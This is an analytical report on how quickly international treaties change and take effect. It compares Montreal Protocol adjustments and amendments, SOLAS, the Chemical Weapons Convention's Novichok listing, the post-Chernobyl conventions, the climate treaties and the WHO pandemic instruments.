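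If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes in favour, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Twenty developed countries could therefore stop it by voting against it.

No one has ever tested either rule. In July 2026 the parties had to settle a disputed committee membership, and the head of the Secretariat hoped they would avoid a vote. It would have been the first under the protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The parties agreed by acclamation. The voting rule may still matter, since a state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain, but nobody can measure that effect from the record.

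Once the parties have adopted an adjustment, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, as the treaty's depositary, notifies them all. The adjustment binds every party six months after the date of that notice, unless the parties have chosen another date. A state cannot opt out by objecting, as it can under tacit acceptance in shipping law. It can avoid the adjustment only by leaving the protocol, which takes a year's notice and is open only to states that have been bound by the CFC controls for four years. An outvoted state would thus be bound for at least some months before it could leave.

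The Vienna Convention's amendment procedure starts in much the same way, except that the fallback vote needs only a plain two-thirds majority. Once adopted, though, an amendment to the protocol by default takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and only among those that have. Negotiators can set a lower threshold, and the London, Montreal and Kigali amendments required only 20 ratifications and set an earliest start date.

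### Months from adoption to legal force

The table gives the dates for each meeting.

| Meeting and date of adoption | Route | In force | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 29 June 1990 | Adjustment | 7 March 1991 | 251 | 8.2 |
| London, 29 June 1990 | Amendment | 10 August 1992 | 773 | 25.4 |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | Adjustment | 22 September 1993 | 301 | 9.9 |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | Amendment | 14 June 1994 | 566 | 18.6 |
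| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | Adjustment | 4 June 1998 | 260 | 8.5 |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | Amendment | 10 November 1999 | 784 | 25.8 |
| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | Amendment | 25 February 2002 | 815 | 26.8 |
| Kigali, 15 October 2016 | Amendment | 1 January 2019 | 808 | 26.5 |

The London adjustment date is in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991), and the Copenhagen date is in a United Nations handbook on the protocol. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997) gives 4 June 1998 for the Montreal adjustments, but another official copy gives 5 June. The Kigali dates are in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019).

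The time saved at each meeting is the longer wait minus the shorter one. This was 773 − 251 = 522 days (17.1 months) for London, 566 − 301 = 265 days (8.7 months) for Copenhagen, and 784 − 260 = 524 days (17.2 months) for Montreal. The average is 437 days, a little over 14 months.

Slow ratification accounts for only part of those gaps. The negotiators had set 1 January 1992 as the earliest date the London Amendment could take effect, and 300 of the 522 days fell before it. The other 222 came after it because the amendment still lacked the twenty ratifications it needed. About 15 states had ratified by New Year. South Africa accepted on 12 May 1992, and the amendment entered into force 90 days later. For the Montreal Amendment, the negotiators' date of 1 January 1999 accounts for 211 of the 524 days, and the wait for ratifications accounts for the other 313.

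The Kigali Amendment took effect on the date set in its text, so the full 26.5 months between adoption and entry into force were planned. The negotiators presumably chose such a late date to give parliaments time to ratify, in which case ratification still caused the delay, but an amendment with an earlier date might have taken effect sooner.

The London Amendment also gave governments more to examine than the adjustments did, because it listed new chemicals, created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and changed the voting rule. New Zealand accepted the amendment three months after its adoption, while India took almost two years, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's ratification list.

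The depositary must notify the parties of adjustments "forthwith", but the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997) records that notice of the 1997 adjustments went out on 5 December, 79 days after the meeting closed. Counting back six months from entry into force gives a gap of about 70 days for the London adjustments and 117 for the Copenhagen ones. Since a proposal must also circulate for six months before the meeting, a party that submits one should expect to wait at least 14 months before the new rule binds anyone. This is much quicker than ratification but far too slow to count as an emergency power.

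### How the CFC phase-out date moved

The 1987 protocol froze developed countries' consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required cuts of 20 per cent from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. It set no date for ending CFC production. Negotiators agreed on this schedule before anyone had explained the Antarctic ozone hole.

Soon after the signing, new scientific evidence made the 1987 schedule look inadequate. Following the Ozone Trends Panel's findings on the ozone hole, *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone: 1989*, the first assessment under Article 6, forecast that even if every country complied, atmospheric chlorine would at least double in the next century and the hole would remain. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties adopted a full phase-out by 2000, with a 50 per cent cut from 1995 and an 85 per cent cut from 1997. They also agreed to meet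 again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule".

The 1991 assessment reported that ozone was thinning over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres in spring and summer as well as in winter. The spring and summer thinning mattered for human health because people spend more time outdoors then. In February 1992 NASA announced record concentrations of chlorine monoxide, the molecule that destroys ozone, over northern latitudes. At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties brought the phase-out forward by four years, to 1 January 1996, with a 75 per cent cut starting in 1994.

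The table shows the legal ceiling on a developed country's consumption, as a percentage of its consumption in 1986.

| Period | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1993 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| January to June 1998 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| July 1998 to December 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
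| From 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The London column contains 100s because the London adjustments deleted the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and put no other cut in its place before 1995. The tightened schedule was therefore looser than the one it replaced for 18 months. The Copenhagen adjustments closed most of that gap.

Under the 1987 text, the ceilings from July 1993 to the end of 1999 would have allowed each developed country a total of 4.75 years' worth of its 1986 consumption. The London schedule reduced that total to 2.95 years' worth, and the Copenhagen schedule reduced it to 1.0. After 1999, the 1987 text would have allowed another half a year's worth every year indefinitely. These totals leave out the exemptions for essential uses and the extra production permitted for developing countries, and a country could always use less than its ceiling. Even so, the two adjustments clearly made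 the treaty much stricter.

The response lag also shortened. Almost seven years passed between the Ozone Trends Panel in March 1988 and the first lower ceiling under the London adjustments in January 1995. The parties took 27 months to adopt the adjustments, which gained legal force 8 months later and brought the first cut 46 months after that. A little over two years passed between the assessment of late 1991 and the Copenhagen cut of January 1994. The adjustment procedure was the same in both cases and took slightly longer the second time, so it cannot explain the shorter lag. Companies had spent the intervening years developing substitutes, and governments had become more alarmed.

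### Did faster legal force bring the cuts forward?

The London adjustments entered into force 17 months before the London amendment, but they did not bring any CFC cut forward, because the first lower ceiling applied only from 1 January 1995. That was almost four years after the adjustments entered into force and 29 months after the amendment did. If the negotiators had put the CFC cuts into the amendment instead, the cuts would still have bound every state that ratified it in time. The United States, Japan, Russia, China and the European Economic Community had all accepted it by August 1992. The benefit of the adjustment procedure at London was that it also bound states that had not yet ratified the amendment.

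The result was different for the Copenhagen cuts. The first new CFC ceiling, a 75 per cent cut, applied from 1 January 1994. The adjustments had entered into force 101 days before that date, but the amendment adopted at the same meeting took effect 164 days after it. If the cuts had been made by amendment, they would have started more than five months late, and possibly a whole year late, because the limits run by calendar year.

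In 1997 the parties brought forward the first cut in methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use on soil and crops, to 1 January 1999. The adjustment was in force by that date, but the Montreal Amendment did not take effect until 313 days later.

So the procedure might have saved at most 5 to 12 months on the cuts agreed at two of the three meetings. This is an upper limit because it assumes that governments and companies would have waited for the cuts to become legally binding, and there is good evidence that some did not. At Helsinki in May 1989, more than a year before the London meeting, governments declared that they would phase out CFCs by 2000. In February 1992, nine months before Copenhagen, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end production by the close of 1995, the date the parties then adopted. An American manufacturer planning its factories in 1993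 faced its own government's deadline whatever procedure the treaty used. Producers in countries with no such deadline had more reason to wait for the treaty.

The parties might also have behaved differently if only the slower route had been available. They could have set the first cut for 1995 and lost a year, or kept 1994 and ratified more quickly. Comparing the dates cannot show which they would have done.

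An adjustment binds every party, while an amendment binds only those that ratify it, which can take many years. The parties passed decisions about ratifying the older amendments at almost every annual meeting, and were still doing so in 2014, 15 years after the Beijing Amendment (UNEP's index of decisions). By July 2025, 163 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment (UNEP's count), and a year later the Earth Negotiations Bulletin put the number at 173 of 198. Without the adjustment procedure, tightening the CFC schedule would have left some states on the 1987 limits, others on the London limits and others on the Copenhagen limits, and customs officers would have had to know which limits applied to each state.

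The parties used trade restrictions to press slow states to ratify amendments. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for trade in that substance, so members must ban imports and exports of it with that state. The threat of losing supplies probably helped all the amendments before Kigali reach 197 ratifications, although this took many years.

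One drawback of automatic legal force is that reluctant states cannot opt out, so they have a strong reason to resist a decision before it is made. Where the parties always work by consensus, these states can hold out for weaker terms. An amendment lets willing states go ahead while the others catch up. Which arrangement cuts pollution sooner depends on whether the reluctant states are large producers, and in the 1990s the largest producers mostly wanted the cuts.

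### Unlisted substances and the wait for a meeting

Article 2(10) requires an amendment to add new substances, so the parties had to use that route for methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone destroyers that industry used as a stopgap for CFCs. Once an amendment has added a substance, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment. They brought HCFCs under control at Copenhagen in 1992 and lowered the cap by adjustment in 1995, reducing one part of the formula from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of a country's 1989 CFC consumption, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The cap applied from 1 January 1996, but because of the procedure's six-month delay, the lower figure took effect only on 5 August, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

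An adjustment is "binding on all parties", but it can change only obligations that a party has already accepted. The 1997 cut in methyl bromide bound only the states that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, because the others had no limit on methyl bromide to adjust.

The Kigali Amendment shows how long it can take to add a new substance to the protocol. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm ozone, but many of them trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, weight for weight. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them in 2009, according to *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (The Indian Express, 2026). Opponents replied that gases that do not harm ozone belonged under the climate treaties. Governments did not agree to the amendment until October 2016. It entered into force in January 2019, the month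 in which most developed countries had to make their first cut.

The Kigali Amendment took almost ten years to go from proposal to legal force. The argument over whether to act took seven of those years, and ratification took just over two. The parties would still have had that argument if they had been able to add HFCs by adjustment, and it might have been harder, since no state could have stayed out of the result. The amendment also extended the fast adjustment procedure. It includes a clause, reproduced in UK government (2024) treaty papers, that lets parties adjust the figures for each gas's warming effect. HFCs are now a listed substance, so the states that have ratified Kigali can tighten the schedule for them without ratifying anything else.

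An adjustment also has to wait for a meeting. The parties normally meet once a year and can call extraordinary sessions, but the six months' notice applies either way. Budget cuts could therefore slow the procedure by making meetings less frequent. In July 2026 the head of the Secretariat warned that its trust fund would fall below the required reserves by 2031, and governments were discussing how often to meet, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Meeting every two years would lengthen the wait for any adjustment by up to a year.

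The parties last used the procedure in November 2018, in Quito, and the adjustments took effect just over seven months later, on 21 June 2019 (Canada Treaty Series, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2019). They loosened the rules slightly by adding to the minor uses for which developed countries could still supply HCFCs after 2020, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment. The procedure is therefore also useful for quickly relaxing a rule that proves too strict.

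No adjustment seems to have been pending in 2025 or 2026. In July 2025, delegates discussed one candidate, the allowance that lets developing countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs to service old equipment between 2030 and 2040. They left it at 2.5 per cent of the baseline and agreed that this required no formal decision. The working group that met in July 2026 to prepare for the November meeting in Kigali had no proposed adjustment among its main issues. Proposals need six months' notice, so it was already too late to submit one. In Kigali, the parties agreed on funding for developing countries for 2027 to 2029, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

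The proposal that would have mattered most to the ozone layer concerned nitrous oxide, which is outside the protocol's annexes. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of the gas, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance that the protocol does not control. It withdrew the request the same week but said it might return to it. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that civil society groups named the gas among the emerging threats at the November meeting. Much of the nitrous oxide that people release comes from fertilised soil, and farmers have no simple replacement for fertiliser. Governments have known about the risk since at least 1985, when an annex to the Vienna Convention listed nitrous oxide among the substances thought to affect the ozone layer and described the human contribution as increasingly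 important. The parties have not limited the gas in the 41 years since, although they have had a treaty, a secretariat, regular scientific assessments and a working amendment procedure.

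## Do fast amendment rules and framework treaties work for other hazards?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have long been able to limit nitrous oxide but have not done so, so a quick response takes more than a working procedure. In shipping and chemical weapons control, fast amendment rules have shortened the time before changes become binding. Framework treaties have a weaker record. Governments made new law fastest after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, when they had no framework treaty, while the climate and pandemic treaties have moved slowly.

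### Ship safety

Governments adopted the 1960 version of SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, on 17 June 1960. It entered into force on 26 May 1965, a year after 15 states had accepted it. Amending it was harder, because two-thirds of the parties had to accept the change. IMO notes that under such rules an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the treaty itself had needed to enter into force. With a hypothetical 90 parties, an amendment would have needed 60 acceptances, four times the original 15.

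Under the rule known as express acceptance, doing nothing had the same effect as refusing an amendment. Most governments that failed to accept one probably had nothing against it, but acceptance took officials' time and sometimes a vote in parliament, and no single government gained much by hurrying.

In November 1965 a fire on the cruise ship Yarmouth Castle killed 90 people, and a year later governments adopted stricter fire rules for passenger ships. Those rules, like the five sets of amendments that followed, never entered into force under the 1960 treaty. They gained legal force only on 25 May 1980, as part of the 1974 convention, thirteen and a half years after their adoption. Passengers boarding in American ports were covered sooner, because Congress passed a law in November 1966 that required foreign cruise ships picking up passengers there to meet the new fire standards from late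 1968.

The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, so a government that wants to stop a technical amendment now has to object. Three disasters led to amendments under the new rule.

| Event | Amendment adopted | In force | Months from event to adoption | Months from adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsizes, 6 March 1987 | 21 April 1988 | 22 October 1989 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
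| Ferry Estonia sinks, 28 September 1994 | 29 November 1995 | 1 July 1997 | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| Terrorist attacks in the United States, 11 September 2001 | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 15.0 | 18.6 |

Even with tacit acceptance, the legal wait took up more than half of each response, and it was about twice as long as the wait for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. The main gain was certainty about whether and when new rules would apply. A shipowner in December 2002 knew that the new security rules would apply from 1 July 2004 and could order equipment and train crews for that date. Under the 1960 treaty, an owner could reasonably expect that an amendment would never bind anyone.

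The quick route covers only technical rules, since the 1974 convention keeps express acceptance for its main articles. It also can't settle a disagreement about how strict a rule should be. After the Estonia sank, the 1995 conference did not adopt the toughest proposal on car ferry stability as a worldwide rule, and northern European states agreed on it among themselves in Stockholm the following February.

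### Chemical weapons and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its three schedules list chemicals that states must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and open to inspection, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1. Members did not change any of the schedules until 2019.

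On 4 March 2018 attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. An American account published by HSToday blames Russia, which denies responsibility. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list Novichoks at the time, but the attack still broke the convention, which bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Costanzi Research explains that listing the Novichoks brought them under the rules on declaration and verification. The delay in listing them therefore affected monitoring but not the ban.

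An ordinary amendment to the convention needs a special conference, where one vote against is enough to defeat it, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for changes to the schedules:

1. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 members, has 90 days to recommend that the members accept or reject it.
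3. If the Council recommends acceptance and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is final.
4. If a member objects, the full conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. The change takes effect for all members 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless they choose another period.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The date the changes took legal force comes from OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

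| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury attack | 4 March 2018 | |
| Three states submit a proposal | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Conference adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Change enters into force | 7 June 2020 | 193 |

The whole response took 826 days, or about 27 months. Russia had put forward a rival list, and its objection to the three states' proposal sent the question to the conference. Without an objection, the change could have been final by mid-April 2019 and in force by mid-October, about eight months earlier than it was. Even at its quickest, the procedure would have taken about a year from the proposal.

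Under the ordinary rules, Russia could have vetoed the change by voting against it, but under the simplified procedure its objection could only force a delay and a wider debate. The conference adopted both lists on the same day, which also brought in a group of carbamate nerve agents. Agreement was not automatic, as CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that delegates could not reach consensus on the organisation's 2020 budget that day.

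Canada had sponsored the change, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date it took effect for Canada, eight months after the general date. Domestic procedure is the most likely reason. If so, national procedures can still delay a rule that needs no ratification.

The response looks much slower when measured from the first public evidence. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, disclosed its existence in 1992 and published formulas in 2008. The simplified procedure had been available since the convention entered into force in 1997, but no government proposed listing the Novichoks for 21 years. Governments had some reason to stay quiet, since a public list of formulas helps poisoners as well as inspectors. The procedure saved time only after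 an attack had persuaded governments to act.

### Chernobyl and the prepared text

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. No broad treaty required it to warn anyone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy. On 21 May 1986, 25 days after the Chernobyl accident, its Board of Governors called for experts to draft two conventions. Experts from 62 countries produced both texts within five weeks, by mid-August, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force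 on 27 October 1986, and the companion convention on emergency assistance on 26 February 1987.

The experts had many earlier texts to work from. From 1959 the IAEA had a plan for arranging help after radiation accidents, and in 1963 it signed an assistance agreement with four Nordic states. In 1967 it circulated model agreements that neighbouring states could copy, and from 1977 several European governments signed bilateral agreements on notification and assistance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the agency drew up two sets of non-binding guidelines, each corresponding to one of the 1986 conventions. The 1984 set covered mutual assistance, and the 1985 set covered which events a state should report to its neighbours and what information to exchange.

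The IAEA's collection of documents on the negotiation includes both sets of guidelines and working drafts of the two conventions. The experts worked from the guidelines, but the conventions went well beyond the earlier bilateral agreements. Those agreements applied only between neighbours, according to Berthold Moser's commentary, reprinted in NEA (2006), a volume from the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The notification convention applies wherever radioactive material from an accident has crossed a border or may do so.

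Prepared text explains only part of the speed. The Chernobyl experts needed at most 35 days for two treaties, while the drafters of the ozone convention spread 42 days over three years, so the amount of work was similar. The ozone convention took longer mostly because of the gaps between meetings, which urgency removed after Chernobyl. The guidelines perhaps saved some weeks of drafting and, more importantly, showed that states already agreed on the outline.

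The negotiators also left out the hardest questions. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but have no duty to do so. Moser calls this a regrettable omission and attributes it to the refusal of nuclear-armed states to accept international rules for their military sectors. The notification convention could take legal force 30 days after only three states had consented to it.

After the same accident, governments also wanted binding rules on reactor safety, but they had no agreed outline for them, and much more was at stake because such rules could force them to rebuild or close plants. They put the subject off. European governments proposed a conference on it in 1990, an expert group met seven times between 1992 and 1994, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994. It entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident, and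 relies mainly on members reviewing each other's reports. The accident and the agency were the same, so the difference probably comes from how demanding the duties were and whether an agreed outline existed, though the two are hard to separate.

The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1963, set rules for compensating victims of nuclear accidents. It was of little use after Chernobyl in 1986 because the Soviet Union had never joined it. Watanabe lists ten parties in 1987, only two of which had nuclear power plants in operation.

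The IAEA's guidelines did not produce a prompt warning of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. They helped drafters write new law faster afterward, but any benefit to people at risk could come only in later accidents.

### Climate

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, it leaves binding controls to later agreements. It also created a conference of its members that normally meets every year. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, set binding emissions limits for developed countries. It entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption and almost 13 years after the framework was adopted. The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, entered into force less than 11 months later.

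The Kyoto Protocol took a long time to enter into force because of its ratification threshold. At least 55 states had to ratify, including developed countries that produced at least 55 per cent of developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced 36.1 per cent of that total, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Russia produced 17.4 per cent, and the remaining developed countries only 46.5 per cent, so the protocol could not enter into force until Russia ratified in November 2004. The threshold protected each state from bearing the costs while the large emitters stayed out, but it also allowed a few states to keep the protocol from taking effect.

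The yearly conference faces a different obstacle, because its members have never agreed on a voting rule, partly because oil-exporting states opposed letting a majority adopt a protocol. The convention required the members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, which in practice means that no state formally objects. At each meeting they apply the draft rules without rule 42, which covers voting, so they decide almost everything of substance by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, a small group including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela objected to an accord that the largest emitters had backed, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

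Under the consensus rule, negotiators have to write a text that the most reluctant state can tolerate, or postpone the question. The lack of voting probably doesn't fully explain the slow pace, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote but never have, though the option may discourage holdouts. The Paris Agreement moved quickly under the same rule and a similar ratification threshold because each state sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it.

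### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote of the World Health Organization's (WHO) members. According to WHO, it adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement this way on 20 May 2025. Eighteen months later, states still could not sign it. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that ratification cannot begin until the Assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

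The annex contains the central bargain, in which countries where a new disease appears would quickly share samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries have long complained that they share samples but do not get fair access to the products, and in 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from WHO for that reason. If these countries ratified the agreement before the annex was settled, they would lose much of their leverage over its terms. Wealthy countries would be equally unwilling to promise vaccines before they knew what access to pathogens and sequences they would get.

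In 1985, negotiators could not agree on ozone controls, so they let the Vienna Convention go to ratification without them. In 2025, governments also postponed the hard part of their treaty, but they made the rest wait until it was settled. This protects the bargain but delays even the parts that nobody disputes.

The Assembly had hoped to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on 1 May the members extended the talks. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that the extension cast doubt on when the agreement could take effect. The new mandate, as quoted by Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries' interests, allowed for a special session of the Assembly in 2026 if the text was ready.

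The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was not ready. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", what a state must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that views were converging but that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds will take place in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

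Adopting the annex would only open the pandemic agreement for signature, and it would then need 60 ratifications. The only earlier treaty that WHO members adopted under the same power, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control of 2003, needed 40 and took 21 months to enter into force. At that pace, the pandemic agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the start of the pandemic that prompted it. Changes to WHO's other binding instrument on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, avoid this wait because they bind every member that does not opt out.

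### Do shallow agreements deepen?

Supporters of framework treaties argue that cooperation changes what governments want. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes describe treaties as continuing relationships in which regular meetings, shared data and pressure to explain their conduct draw states into stronger commitments. A government that joins with few obligations hears the evidence each year, builds a ministry whose officials care about the subject and learns whether its neighbours keep their promises.

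The number of protocols added to the treaty on air pollution across European borders is weaker evidence than it seems that framework treaties work. Governments adopted the treaty in 1979 with a monitoring programme but no binding limits on any pollutant. Six years later, at Helsinki, a group of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, and further protocols on other pollutants followed into the late 1990s. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) compared states that ratified the Helsinki protocol with states that did not, allowing for the fact that states choose whether to join. Emissions fell in the states that ratified, but those states were already going to cut sulphur, and the protocol itself had no detectable effect.

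The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this selection problem central to their criticism. In a 1996 article, they defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply readily with shallow agreements because these require little change, so a good compliance record doesn't show whether deeper cooperation will follow. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) modelled how treaties grow. In the model, a group that starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits others later often reaches a deeper agreement than one that includes every state from the start.

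An invented example shows why. Seven states each emit 100 units of a pollutant, and their preferred cuts are 60, 50, 40, 20, 10, 10 and 0. If all seven negotiate under majority rule, they settle on 20 each, the middle preference, because a majority would vote down anything higher or lower. The total cut is 140. Under consensus, the state that prefers 0 can block any cut. If the three states that want the largest cuts make their own treaty, they settle on 50 each, their middle preference, for a total of 150 with four states still outside. A newcomer must accept a cut of 50 to join, and may do so if membership brings something it wants, such as trade.

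The small treaty would lose its advantage over the broad one if production moved to the four countries outside it and each emitted 2.5 units more. For a hazard that can cross borders from any one country, a treaty that starts with few members may also leave out the state that matters most, as the nuclear liability treaty did.

The ozone case, which supporters of frameworks usually cite, fits the critics' model well. Only 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day. It could enter into force with 11 ratifications, provided those states accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and its trade restrictions gave outsiders a reason to join. The climate convention had nearly universal membership from early on, made decisions by consensus and had no comparable penalty for staying out of its protocol, and it moved much more slowly. The comparison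 does not settle the dispute, because replacing CFCs was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels. There is good evidence that frameworks gather knowledge, since their members do monitor and report, but little evidence that this knowledge leads reluctant governments to accept costly controls sooner.

### Which conditions go with speed

The lags in the table run from the event that prompted the law to the date the law took effect.

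| Hazard | Starting event | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, notification | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | In force 27 October 1986 | 6 months |
| Novichok agents | Salisbury, 4 March 2018 | In force 7 June 2020 | 27 months |
| Ship and port security | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | In force 1 July 2004 | 34 months |
| Reactor safety | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | In force October 1996 | 10½ years |
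| Pandemics | WHO's alarm over COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | Not open for signature in November 2026 | Over 6¾ years |

The two responses that used a fast amendment rule were slower than the response to Chernobyl, for which governments had to write new treaties. Amendment rules fix how long the legal stage takes, and in the maritime and Hague cases most of that time was a waiting period the rules impose. The Chernobyl negotiators already had a text to work from, and they chose a short waiting period and a threshold of three states for the treaties to take effect.

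Governments tend to act faster when a measure demands little of them, and this pattern is more consistent than the link between speed and any legal feature. Reporting an accident or declaring a nerve agent that few laboratories hold demands little of a government, while reactor safety, emissions limits and vaccine sharing all require some states to give up money or control. A shock also helps, but it is not sufficient. Chernobyl and COVID-19 were both enormous shocks, and governments still took years to settle the more demanding parts.

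Ship security is the exception because governments adopted expensive rules quickly. Adoption took 15 months, and the OECD estimated in 2003 that the rules would cost ship operators about $1.3 billion at the start. The United States had passed its own port security law a few weeks before the IMO vote, with the same deadline of July 2004, and ships that failed to comply risked losing access to American ports. Congress had put the same pressure on cruise ships in 1966, and the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions work in a similar way. When countries with large markets are willing to shut out those who refuse, governments and firms have a reason to accept an expensive rule quickly. The climate and pandemic treaties have nothing equivalent.

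## Did the International Health Regulations make outbreaks known sooner?

Unlike the stalled Pandemic Agreement, the International Health Regulations are already in force. They offer a good test of whether law made in advance speeds up detecting and reporting outbreaks, because researchers have dated the stages of several hundred outbreaks from before and after the current rules took effect. Outbreaks were discovered sooner over that period, but most of the measured gain came before the rules applied. Public reporting, which the rules address more directly than discovery, improved less.

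### The rules of 2005

WHO's members adopted the first version of the regulations in 1951. By the 1970s states had to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and routinely neglected to, according to the Transparency Policy Project. In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a revision, but eight years later it still had no agreed text.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) ended the delay in revising the regulations. The Chinese health ministry reported the disease to WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. SARS spread to 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people in eight months (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting*). The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, 27 months after China's report. SARS,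 like Chernobyl, pushed governments to finish an agreement that had been in preparation for years.

The regulations entered into force under their opt-out rule on 15 June 2007, almost 25 months after adoption. That was a longer wait than for ship safety amendments or Montreal Protocol adjustments.

Under the best-known duty, a state must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it may amount to a PHEIC, notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The regulations set out four questions: whether the event is serious, is unusual, might spread abroad or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must report the event, even if nobody has identified the disease. When researchers tested the questions on national officials, about 82 per cent agreed with an expert panel on the events that it considered notifiable, but only about half did on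 the others. The officials tended to report too much.

WHO also gained the right to act on unofficial sources, such as news reports. Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?*, trace this power to Article 9. WHO can ask the state concerned to verify a report and may inform other states without waiting for confirmation. Under the older system, governments controlled the flow of information.

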